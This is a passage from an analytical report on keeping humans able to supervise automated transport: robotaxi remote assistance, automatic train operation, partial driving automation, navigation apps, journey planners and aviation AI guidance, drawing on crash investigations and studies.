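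The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning that people monitor a system less carefully when it seldom fails. Complacency may well have contributed, but she had put the phone in place before the trip began. The crash is therefore weak evidence about whether someone who is trying to watch can stay attentive. It also isn't evidence of lost skill, because the NTSB ruled out her experience and knowledge of the system as factors.

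The company had also removed other protections. About five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It filmed the operators but rarely reviewed the videos. It had switched off Volvo's emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. When Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy, a standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

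This is a strong argument for giving fast emergencies to a second automatic system instead of a person. Bainbridge similarly concluded that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

### Train drivers who no longer drive

Railways are planning a similar change for some train drivers. Under the second of four grades of automatic train operation (ATO), the train accelerates, brakes and stops at stations by itself. The driver stays in the cab, watches the system and the line, and takes over if necessary. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) studied this grade for a European rail research programme.

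The Swedish part of the study was a desk exercise. The researchers observed what drivers on the Iron Ore Line do now and used earlier research to predict how ATO would change it. They predicted more fatigue, boredom, skill loss and slow reactions, and recommended checking these predictions with experts or through field observations.

The Dutch part simulated the line from Hoofddorp to Weesp, which runs through Schiphol Airport. Seven train drivers, 13 traffic controllers (who set routes and talk to drivers) and six network controllers (who replan and cancel trains) took part. Each team worked through a session with late trains and one with a police incident and a points failure, first with today's trains and then with ATO. After each session, participants rated their workload on a seven-point scale.

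| Average workload | Late trains, today | Late trains, ATO | Disruption, today | Disruption, ATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train drivers | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Traffic controllers | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Network controllers | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The drivers' workload hardly changed, though only three of them rated the first ATO session. The controllers' workload rose, and the increase was significant when trains were late. ATO follows the planned times, so someone has to change the plan when a train is late. Dutch traffic controllers currently handle such delays locally without changing the planned times. With ATO, network controllers had to replan the trains, and the software did not detect or resolve conflicts for them.

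Everyone repeated the same scenarios with ATO and said the repetition made them easier, so familiarity may have hidden part of the increase. But the simulator had faults and many controllers did not know the area, which could have raised their ratings. Dressler and colleagues treat the results as a guide for further development. The traffic and network controllers did not find the current set-up acceptable for live use.

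The simulation provides little evidence on whether drivers could still step in. It did not measure their attention or skill, they drove with ATO for only about an hour, and technical limits ruled out simulating an emergency. The participants were also test drivers who had tried ATO before. In discussions afterwards, they named boredom, reduced attention and loss of skill as risks. These concerns are reasonable because the drivers know the job, but they are opinions rather than measurements.

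Some drivers wanted the display to show when ATO would start braking. Without this information, a driver who expects the train to brake must either take over too early or wait to see what happens. At 140 km/h, the train travels almost 200 metres during a five-second wait.

Dressler and colleagues offer eight guidelines. Four concern development: involving users in the design, involving the affected organisations, making sure people and procedures are as ready as the technology, and keeping the system simple. The other four concern introduction: training staff before the system starts, giving middle managers clear responsibility for the change, keeping everyone informed of how roles are changing, and testing with users, including when equipment has partly failed. They drew these from earlier studies and from what the operators said mattered most. They did not test whether following the guidelines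 keeps drivers able to take over.

### One person for many vehicles

A remote supervisor can be available to many vehicles at once. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, or about one for every 43 cars. Nobody could watch 43 cars continuously, so a car contacts an agent when it needs help deciding what to do.

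*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) describes how seven American companies use remote staff to support their cars. The staff generally give guidance and do not steer or brake, although Tesla's can drive a car at up to 10 mph. All seven companies refused to say how often staff intervene, so it is impossible to calculate how many cars one person can safely support.

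This arrangement removes the need for constant attention, but the agent starts with no knowledge of the situation. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo car stopped near a school bus and prompted a remote agent to say whether the bus had active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and nobody crashed. The car had cautiously stopped before the agent made the error.

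Senator Markey asks in his report whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence contributed to the Austin incident. He criticises Waymo for having half of its agents overseas, where messages take about 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 in the United States. But the agent in the Austin incident was in Michigan. The extra tenth of a second also matters little when a car is stopped and waiting for an answer, though it could matter a great deal if someone were steering the car remotely.

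The number of agents can matter more. If each of 3,000 cars asks one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, 25 agents are busy on average, so 70 is plenty. But if a power cut leaves 500 cars needing an answer after every two minutes of driving, all 70 agents working only on these cars can give 140 answers a minute, and each car waits about a minute for its turn. With 1,000 cars, the wait would be more than four and a half minutes.

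San Francisco had a power cut of this kind on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but a surge of confirmation requests created a backlog and some cars added to the congestion, as Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and Waymo should have suspended the service sooner.

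Some robotaxis were also blocking each other. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, notes that an agent who treats each car separately may struggle to clear them, because one car may have to move before another can. The job then starts to resemble a train dispatcher's, and the agent needs a view of the whole street.

There is less evidence for trains. Dressler and colleagues report that Dutch and Swiss railways have demonstrated remote driving in yards. However, several of the project's reports were still under review in March 2026.

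### Keeping supervisors able to act

Procter and Rouncefield report that controllers in the UK must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to stay qualified. That may not be enough, because a controller could spend all 14 hours on quiet nights and never handle a difficult conflict. If AI agents take over routine control, regulators will also have to decide whether supervising an agent counts towards the 14 hours. If it does, a controller could meet the requirement without giving any instructions.

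Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. In one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. The operators may have been bored, but they were also getting practice. On a railway, a driver could drive one trip in four by hand. The railway would then lose some of the punctuality and energy savings that automatic train operation (ATO) is meant to bring, and the loss would be greatest on the busiest lines.

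Job rotation can help supervisors stay attentive, because nobody has to watch for hours, but frequent changes reduce their awareness of the traffic. If supervisors swap every 30 minutes and each needs 10 minutes to get to know the traffic, the person in charge doesn't fully understand it a third of the time. Overlapping the shifts would solve this but needs more staff. Procter and Rouncefield say only that rotation, continued hands-on work and training in how agents behave may help.

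Simulators are the best place to practise rare emergencies, since real ones may be years apart. Bainbridge writes that a simple simulator is enough to teach how a system generally behaves, but training fast reactions requires a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommends that training for extreme situations teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also warns that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, even though managers may see the least reason for it in those systems.

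The tool can also hand over control sooner. By 2.7 seconds before impact, Uber's software had changed its classification of the pedestrian several times, and it could have warned the operator that the classification was uncertain. An alert at that point would have been much more useful than one at 0.2 seconds. But it would also have sounded for many harmless objects, and operators might have learned to ignore it. If the vehicle slowed gently while the classification was uncertain, the operator would gain time without having to do anything.

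Some faults develop slowly, which makes early warning easier, but automation can hide them by compensating. If a brake is dragging, for instance, automatic train operation might apply more power and keep the train on time, whereas a driver at the controls would feel the train was sluggish. A display that showed the extra power could alert the driver long before the brake overheated.

After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that raise an alert when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and changed the software to keep a record of an object's earlier positions. The NTSB thought the changes to supervision began to address the problem, although the cameras don't measure whether operators understand what they see.

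### Responsibility without control

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency, the pedestrian's crossing, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign legal blame. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

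She had a realistic chance to act, because an attentive operator could probably have stopped the car. Suppose instead that a parked van had hidden the pedestrian until 1.2 seconds before impact, and that the alert had come a second after that. An attentive operator would still have been formally in charge but would have had almost no time to respond, so it would make no sense to blame them for failing to prevent the crash.

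An employer can hold supervisors responsible for watching without holding them responsible for every rescue that fails. This responds to the objection that supervisors who face no blame have less reason to pay attention. It is fair to blame an operator for streaming a television show while supervising, but the company should be responsible for an alert that comes 0.2 seconds before impact, because its engineers had months to consider that design.

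Employers can find out in advance what they can reasonably expect of operators. If 100 trained and attentive operators face the same emergency in a simulator and only 20 prevent the crash, the company can expect its safety plan to fail in about four out of five such emergencies. It can then give operators more time to react, add automatic braking or stop its vehicle tests. If it continues without changing anything, it bears most of the responsibility for the next crash of that kind.

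Some of the Dutch train drivers pointed out that they would still be responsible for the train and could be blamed for ATO's errors, which was one reason they wanted to see when it planned to brake. Billings's principle is that people can only command a system if they are informed about it. By that principle, a railway has a weak case for blaming drivers who miss an error if it withheld the information they needed to catch it.

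## Tools for travellers: driver assistance, navigation and journey planning

A railway that gives its train drivers a new system can train them, limit where they use it and review how they used it. A carmaker or the publisher of a phone app can do much less. Drivers don't have to pass a course before switching on a car's automatic steering, and they have no colleague to ask if they wonder why the car isn't slowing down. Travellers' abilities also vary more than those of air traffic controllers, who have all met the same medical and professional standards. One journey planner may have to serve a commuter who knows the stations well, a visitor who can't read the signs and a traveller who is blind or partially sighted.

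Their goals may also differ from the provider's. A controller and an air traffic service both want to keep aircraft apart, whereas a driver wants to get home and the navigation company may want to sell advertising. For travellers, the tests of augmentation therefore become:

- Do they know what the tool does, what it leaves to them and what else they could choose?
- Can they easily refuse its advice or switch it off?
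- Can they finish the journey safely if it fails?

A passenger whose phone dies at a rural station at 11 p.m. may not have the colleagues and back-up procedure that an airline dispatcher has when software crashes.

### Cars that steer while the driver watches

Partial automation steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over whenever the system can't cope. This is the same job that professional supervisors find difficult, given to people with no training for it. (Driverless taxis, which IIHS (2026) found to have 68% lower crash rates than human drivers, do not ask their passengers to supervise.)

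Two fatal crashes in early 2024 each involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving on certain mapped highways. Neither the driver nor the car braked in either crash. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs what the drivers were doing.

In San Antonio, the Ford hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph and killed its driver. Another car had swerved around the Honda moments earlier. A camera on the Ford's steering column recorded where the driver looked during the last five seconds:

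| Where the driver looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

Ford's system warned drivers only after they had looked away from the road for five seconds without a break, and a brief glance back restarted the clock. In principle, a driver could keep alternating between 4.5 seconds looking at the screen and 0.4 seconds looking at the road without ever getting a warning. The driver would be looking away 92% of the time, and at 75 mph the car would travel about 150 metres during each look at the screen.

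Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has a stricter standard for its top ratings. The car must also warn a driver who looks away for a total of 10 seconds within 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so this rule might well have produced another warning. But he had already received two. The second came eight seconds before the crash, and three seconds after it he was looking at the screen again. A driver who ignores warnings may need a car that slows down or stops offering the feature, not just a better timer.

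The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and driving at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone when she hit two stationary cars, killing their drivers. The camera recorded her as looking ahead, but she was probably looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put another person in the same position, the system consistently classified looking at the phone as looking through the windscreen.

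These drivers also could not have learned an important limitation from the owner's manual. Above 65 mph, the car's cruise control was designed not to slow down for vehicles its sensors had never detected moving. Ford made this choice because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and braking for a bridge on a busy motorway is also dangerous. The decision was reasonable, but Ford said in the manual only that the system was not a collision warning or avoidance system. Ford also did not expect the separate emergency braking system to respond reliably to a stationary car at that speed in the dark. A driver who had seen the car slow smoothly behind moving traffic for months would have had good reason to expect it to slow for a stopped car.

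Ford pointed to the alcohol in one of the crashes and said it would seriously consider the NTSB's recommendations, Shepardson reported. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, had three BlueCruise investigations open at the time. Stopped vehicles are a problem for other systems too. Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that NHTSA began investigating openpilot, driver assistance software that owners can add to their cars, in September 2026, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11.

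### How attention changes over a month

Crash investigations cover the worst cases. For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues instead filmed 29 people in the Boston area who each drove a 2017 Volvo for four weeks. The car had Pilot Assist, a partial automation system designed for use with hands on the wheel. Analysts recorded how often the drivers handled a phone, used the car's controls, ate, groomed themselves or did something similar on motorways and other limited-access roads. The drivers took part in three groups, with software updates between one group and the next. The table gives the percentage of driving time they spent on these activities.

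| | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 12.1 | 16.8 | 5.7 | 18.8 |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 12.8 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 24.7 |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 15.2 | 18.7 | 31.8 | 33.7 |

Groups A and B were careful with Pilot Assist at first, but later became more than three times as likely to do something else while driving. Group C did other things about a third of the time from the start. Its drivers spent far more time on motorways, and their training had emphasised the system's benefits. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), the journal version of the study, suggests that driving so much in conditions that suited the system may have made them comfortable with it sooner.

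The figures are less reliable than they look. Group B's 24.7% comes from only 0.6 hours of driving, so it represents about nine minutes, nearly all spent on activities like eating and grooming. The difference between Pilot Assist and manual driving was statistically significant for group B in the second fortnight and group C in the first, but not for group A in either. The cars are also old now, and later software updates changed their steering and warnings.

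In a more favourable interpretation, a driver who plans to eat a sandwich might wait for a quiet stretch of motorway and switch on Pilot Assist first. The automation would then change when people eat, though not necessarily how much, and eating with it on is probably safer than eating without it. But it helps only with hazards that the car can handle, which exclude a stopped car that the system will not respond to.

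Drivers also adapt to the systems that monitor them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, reports in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that many people using Tesla's Autopilot soon learned the timing of its reminders. IIHS president David Harkey said that people trained to think attention "means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do just that. When IIHS first rated the safeguards in partial automation systems in 2024, it rated 11 of 14 systems poor, two marginal and one acceptable (James, 2024, *IIHS introduces safeguard ratings for partial driving automation systems*).

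The European Union has required distraction warnings in new car models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no equivalent requirement, though the NTSB wants one. In September 2026 a member of Congress urged NHTSA to act on misuse of Tesla's systems, including by drivers who fall asleep (Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026)).

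### What drivers think the car can do

Some drivers are inattentive on purpose, while others misunderstand what the system can do. CBT News reported that in a 2022 survey of 600 regular users, 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, as did 42% of those with Tesla's Autopilot and 12% of those with Nissan's ProPilot Assist. All three systems required constant supervision. The large gap between brands suggests that design and marketing matter, though people who want a self-driving car may also favour certain brands.

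The way a driver assistance system handles steering can affect what drivers do. Some systems switch off when the driver turns the wheel, while others stay on and let the driver make small corrections. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, most drivers believe their system shares the steering, whether or not it does. Those whose cars do share it were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. These answers need checking against video of what drivers actually do, but the result is promising because shared steering gives drivers a reason to stay involved that doesn't depend on a warning.

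Making driver assistance easy to override also carries risks. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports a 2026 NTSB finding that a driver whose Tesla hit a Texas house, killing a 76-year-old woman, had overridden the driver assistance by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Drivers need to be able to override the car, for instance to get out of the way of a lorry. But if the car always accelerates when the pedal is pressed, it will do so even when the driver meant to brake. It could reasonably limit acceleration on a full press when there is a wall ahead, provided its sensors can reliably tell a wall from an open road.

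### Which features prevent crashes

The best evidence of benefit is for features that assist drivers but leave them to do the driving. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and US government bodies, combines equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. For each feature, the analysts compared the crashes it was meant to prevent with control crashes, which they used as a proxy for how much the vehicles were on the road. They also adjusted for differences between drivers, conditions and cars.

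| Feature | Type of crash | Reduction, all crashes | Reduction, fatal or serious crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Hitting the vehicle in front | 49.1% | 41.8% |
| Emergency braking for pedestrians | Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | 8.5% (injury crashes only) | 10.0% |
| Lane departure warning | Leaving the road | Not significant | Not significant |
| Warning and lane keeping | Leaving the road | 5.3% | Not significant |
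| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | Leaving the road | 4.4% | 12% |

Lane keeping steers a drifting car back into its lane, while lane centring steers continuously and is one of the two main parts of partial automation. Adding lane centring made no detectable difference to crashes overall. The estimated reduction in the worst crashes was 12%, but this figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 21.2%.

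The study counts cars that had a feature, whether or not it was on. Drivers use lane keeping less than the other features, so its effect when switched on could be larger than the measured effect. If half of the drivers had turned it off, and they were otherwise similar to the rest, a 5% reduction across all equipped cars would mean a reduction of about 10% in the cars that used it. Lower use could also explain some of the gap between lane features and emergency braking, which few people have a reason to switch off.

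IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation as a complete package prevents crashes, and Harkey compared it to convenience features such as power windows and heated seats. Nissans with the system crashed less on motorways, but also on roads with limits of 35 mph or below, where drivers would rarely have used it. Something else about those cars or their owners may therefore explain the difference. The studies covered older BMW and Nissan models, so newer systems with better sensors and monitoring could do better.

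Emergency braking probably works so well partly because the driver does not have to do anything new. It intervenes in the last moments before a collision, when a distracted driver would otherwise do nothing, and if it fails, an attentive driver is already in control. With partial automation, the driver has to be ready to take over if the system fails.

### Speed assistance that the driver can override

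Intelligent speed assistance also leaves the driver in charge. The car detects speed limit signs or looks up the limit on a map. The passive version warns a driver who is speeding, with a sound, a light or a vibration. The active version makes the accelerator harder to press or limits the car's speed. European Union rules have required some form of it in all new cars since July 2024, and the driver can override it or switch it off for the journey.

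This system does well on the tests for travellers. Drivers can easily understand its message because they can compare it with the road signs, and they can override it by pressing the pedal. If the system misses a sign, they are still driving and can check the speedometer, though those who have come to rely on the beep may check it less often.

How much it helps depends on the settings. Ford's version, which sets the cruise control to the speed limit, let drivers choose a speed up to 20 mph above the limit, and BlueCruise worked without it. In the Philadelphia work zone, the most permissive setting would have allowed 65 mph. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so the Ford would have carried about 18% less energy at 65 mph than at 72 mph. At the posted 45 mph, it would have carried 61% less, and its warning and braking systems would have been more likely to help. The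 NTSB wants Ford to tighten the tolerance, taking account of traffic and the road. A firm limit seems easier to justify when the car is driving itself than when a person is driving by hand, because the driver can take over to go faster.

### What turn-by-turn directions do to knowledge of the route

A navigation app chooses the route for the traveller. Someone who follows turn-by-turn directions can reach an address without learning how the streets connect, and may then get lost if the phone fails.

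In an early experiment by Burnett and Lee, described in *Smartphones and Cognition*, experienced drivers drove to a destination in a simulated neighbourhood. Half studied a map for as long as they liked and then drove from memory. The others saw the map for only 20 seconds and followed spoken directions. The guided drivers formed a poorer mental map of the neighbourhood, but they also had less time to study the map, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the directions from the effect of studying.

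*GPS use and navigation ability*, by Miola, Muffato and colleagues, reviews 23 studies and combines the results of 18. It reports correlations, which range from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

| What the studies measured | Correlation with GPS use | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the environment | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
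| Finding the way | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 |

A correlation of −0.18 is small. If we split people into heavier and lighter GPS users, about 56% of the lighter users would have above-average knowledge of the environment, compared with 44% of the heavier users (assuming both quantities follow a bell curve). The result for wayfinding is too uncertain to show whether GPS helps or harms it.

The experiments also disagree. Of those in which people used GPS, two found that they knew the environment better afterwards, two found that they knew it less well and two found no difference. The results depend partly on what GPS is compared with. In 2008 Ishikawa and colleagues found that GPS users judged directions and drew maps less accurately than people without an aid, but in 2019 Ishikawa found that they judged directions about as well as people with paper maps. Miola and colleagues rated 69% of the studies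 as having a moderate to high risk of bias.

It is harder still to show that years of GPS use weaken a person's abilities. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments and found that those with more GPS experience had worse spatial memory when they had to navigate without it. They retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more steeply. Following the same people over time is the right way to test for this effect, but the sample was very small.

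Poor navigators may simply use GPS more. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* reports that healthy older people who depended on GPS rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on objective tests. Confidence seems to have affected their use of GPS more than ability did. Directions may enable a nervous driver to go out instead of staying at home, which is a large benefit compared with the drawback of a slightly vaguer mental map.

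Most drivers may also lose very little by forgetting how to navigate. If a phone fails on one trip in 500 and the driver wastes 20 minutes, the average loss is 2.4 seconds per trip, far less than the minute per trip an app might save. The calculation changes for people to whom a failure could do more harm than a 20-minute delay, such as a driver caught in a flood without a signal, or a blind pedestrian. An app can reduce the harm by saving the map on the phone and showing the whole route before the first turn, and neither makes the directions slower to follow.

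### One journey, two routes and three interests

A driver who doesn't mind losing the skill of navigating may still care whose interests the directions serve. Suppose 1,000 drivers an hour travel from the same suburb to the same business park. The ring road always takes 30 minutes, because it has plenty of room. The road through town takes 10 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 50 cars that use it in the hour.

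If every app recommends the fastest route, drivers will go through town until that is no quicker than the ring road. This happens only when all 1,000 drivers go through town, and each takes 30 minutes. A traffic authority trying to reduce total travel time would send only 500 through town. They would take 20 minutes and the other 500 would take 30, so the average would fall to 25. A navigation company that earned money from a service area on the ring road would earn the most by sending everyone along the ring road.

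| Who the recommendation serves | Cars through town | Time through town | Time on ring road | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each driver | 1,000 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| The network | 500 | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 25 minutes |
| The provider | 0 | 10 minutes if anyone went | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

Dividing drivers between the town and the ring road to minimise total travel time leaves nobody worse off than if everyone chose the fastest route. However, a driver sent to the ring road could save ten minutes by ignoring the advice and driving through town. This would delay each of the 500 other drivers there by 1.2 seconds, or ten minutes in total.

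The app does not need to hide the quicker route to keep most of the scheme's benefit. If 100 of the 500 drivers assigned to the ring road refuse, the town route takes 22 minutes and the average journey time rises only from 25 minutes to 25.2, which preserves 96% of the benefit. The app could tell drivers that the ring road is ten minutes slower today, explain why, and give them the town route tomorrow. If nearly everyone refused, the benefit would disappear, but drivers would be no worse off than without the scheme.

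The provider's version is harder to defend and harder to notice. A driver on the ring road sees the same 30-minute journey under all three policies, so only the alternative route and the reason for the recommendation show which policy the app is following. The choice also affects people who live in town, who get 1,000, 500 or no cars an hour depending on the policy, but the app shows nothing about them.

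### Journey planners and chatbots

Train passengers face a similar problem when a journey planner lists the shortest scheduled journey first. Suppose one option takes an hour with a four-minute change, and another takes 75 minutes without a change. If passengers miss the connection 30% of the time and then wait an hour, the first option takes 78 minutes on average. The direct train is faster on average and a much safer choice for someone who has to reach a hospital appointment on time. A wheelchair user who needs eight minutes to change platforms by lift would miss the connection every time, and could not use this route at all if the lift were broken.

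A planner can support an informed choice by showing the chance of making the connection and asking how long the passenger needs to change. During a disruption it also needs current information. The forecasts behind such tools can perform poorly when several faults coincide, as Deutsche Bahn's do, so a planner should show when it last received information and whether it has a reliable estimate. "No forecast yet, next update at 18:10" is more useful than a departure time that is repeatedly pushed back by five minutes, because the passenger can decide whether to wait or take a taxi.

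Chatbots make it easier to ask a question in ordinary words, but their mistakes can be hard to recognise. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. It argued that Moffatt could have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars, and said that he had no reason to believe one part of its website over another.

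It seems right to hold a company liable for its chatbot's wrong answers. Passengers ask the chatbot because they don't know the rules, so they can hardly be expected to spot an answer that breaks them, whereas a controller can check one tool against another. Liability also gives the company a reason to prevent wrong answers.

TravelPlanner, a benchmark introduced in early 2024, asks language models to plan an itinerary within a budget and other constraints. GPT-4, then among the strongest models, met all the requirements in 0.6% of cases. Later that year, other researchers had a language model translate each request into formal constraints and left the search to a solver, which succeeded more than 90% of the time. Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4, so its score is a poor guide to their performance. Dividing the work this way is still useful, because a passenger can read back "arrive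 by 10:00, no stairs, under 60 euros" and correct a misunderstanding before the search begins. But success with a fixed database of flights and hotels doesn't show that a chatbot would give good advice to someone on a platform whose train has just disappeared from the board.

### Tools designed with blind travellers

Navigation software can help blind people travel without depending on another person. In a 2019 study of airport accessibility, Guerreiro and colleagues first held two focus groups with people with visual impairments, who said that they had to rely on sighted guides in airports and that getting around independently was a main challenge. The researchers then fitted an airport with Bluetooth beacons that let a phone determine its location and give spoken directions. Blind and partially sighted people used the system to complete routes they would need on a real trip, making few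 or no navigation errors.

The tool replaces part of the escort's job but gives the traveller more control. Someone with an escort usually goes straight to the gate and waits, while someone with directions can stop for coffee. Without the earlier discussions, a designer who had only watched escorts at work might have built a faster way to call one.

An earlier study by Sato and colleagues tested similar software, NavCog3, in a large shopping centre, first with 10 visually impaired people and then with 43 who could choose where to go. The software gave directions and also described nearby shops and landmarks such as tactile paving. Landmarks let a blind person check the phone's estimate of their position against what is under their feet or cane. Without them, an error of a few metres might send the person to the wrong door with no sign of the mistake.

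The limits of these tools matter more to their users than a lost signal does to a driver. Beacons can't detect a suitcase left in a corridor, so visually impaired users still need a cane or a guide dog. Somebody has to install the beacons, replace their batteries and update the map when a passage closes. A successful trial in one well-equipped building is little evidence of how well the tools would work in a station without beacons.

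### When the staff leave

A company that offers a good app may conclude that it needs fewer staff. In July 2023, train companies in England proposed closing most of their ticket offices, pointing out that only about 12% of tickets were sold there. They planned to move staff onto platforms and concourses, and said passengers would get more help there. The argument is serious, because staff in a ticket office can't help a passenger onto a train, and most people can buy tickets on a phone or at a machine.

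But the share of tickets sold is a poor guide to who would lose out. Suppose 1,000 people a day use a station and 120 buy their tickets at the counter. If 100 of them could use a machine with a little trouble, closing the counter would barely affect them. The other 20 may be unable to travel. They might be blind and unable to use a touchscreen, unable to use or afford a smartphone, paying in cash, or unsure which tickets they are allowed to use. A survey of app users would miss nearly all of them, and average satisfaction among the remaining passengers could go up.

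The consultation drew about 750,000 responses, and disabled people's organisations were prominent critics. The official passenger watchdogs objected to the closures, and in October 2023 the government asked the companies to withdraw the plans.

Moving staff onto the platform can help disabled passengers, provided the staff are there when a train arrives and blind passengers can find them. An app can book a ramp for a wheelchair user, but somebody has to put it in place. If that person's shift ends before a delayed last train arrives, the passenger may be unable to get off, even with a confirmed booking and accurate information about the delay.

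## How human-centred design is specified and tested

In a human-centred design process, the people who will use a tool help to design it and try out prototypes. The result is human-centred if they make better decisions with the tool than without it. The ISO standard for human-centred design sets out a process. Following it makes a good result more likely, but a company can consult users at every stage and still build a tool that makes their decisions worse.

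Suppose a railway holds ten workshops on a tool that advises train dispatchers to hold the local train. The dispatchers find the screen cluttered, so the designers remove the forecast arrival time and the 84-second margin. The dispatchers try the new version and give it a higher usability score. But when the driver of the intercity train reports a sticking door, a dispatcher can no longer see that two more minutes of delay would make the advice wrong.

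The railway was right to hold the workshops, because dispatchers know better than anyone what gets in their way, but they are much less able to tell a designer what they will overlook. The railway could have found out what they would overlook by testing both versions with some wrong recommendations before it removed the margin.

### What designers are asked to do

Smith, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, advise the FAA on AI for air traffic control, traffic flow management and maintenance. They focus on decision support tools, including those that raise alerts, help diagnose faults or recommend plans. The guidance is for both the programme managers who buy these tools and the people who develop them. SMART falls within its scope because it is a traffic flow tool, but projects are not required to follow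 the guidance.

For aircraft, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) tells designers to treat AI as a computer, not a person. Under the roadmap, AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot. The FAA reasons that describing AI in human terms blurs responsibility. When software takes over a task, responsibility shifts from the pilot to the designer, who must state which duties remain with people. Pilots who think of the software as a colleague may also expect it to fail as a person would.

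European projects talk much more about "human-AI teaming" than the FAA does, but designers of aviation assistants are unsure whether they need it. In *Human-AI Teaming*, van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues (2025) describe a workshop where one open question was when to build a teammate and when a tool would be enough. They conclude that current automation is not yet good enough for effective teaming. The FAA's language seems safer, but under either approach designers have to decide who does each task and what happens when the software hands a task back.

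EASA's guidance is more closely tied to legislation. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover Levels 1 and 2, and a second proposal to build them into the rules for each field of aviation was due in 2026. The draft guidance of June 2026, on which EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August, also covers reinforcement learning and symbolic AI.

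In September 2026 EASA also suggested questions that aviation authorities could ask developers, including what the tool should not be used for, whether its tests cover abnormal cases, how the company will notice if performance declines after launch, and whether the role expected of the person is realistic. For the prototype that reorders landings and take-offs unless the controller objects, a good answer to the last question would need evidence that busy controllers notice a change before the veto period ends.

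EASA wants more evidence for tools that people rely on more. An AI tool may not need formal qualification if an approved organisation uses it and fully and independently verifies its output. An airline dispatcher who recalculates the fuel with separate software, for example, has verified the tool's figure, but one who glances at a route and accepts it has not. The Swedish controllers who accepted 19 of 20 recommendations without inspecting the conflicts had not verified them either.

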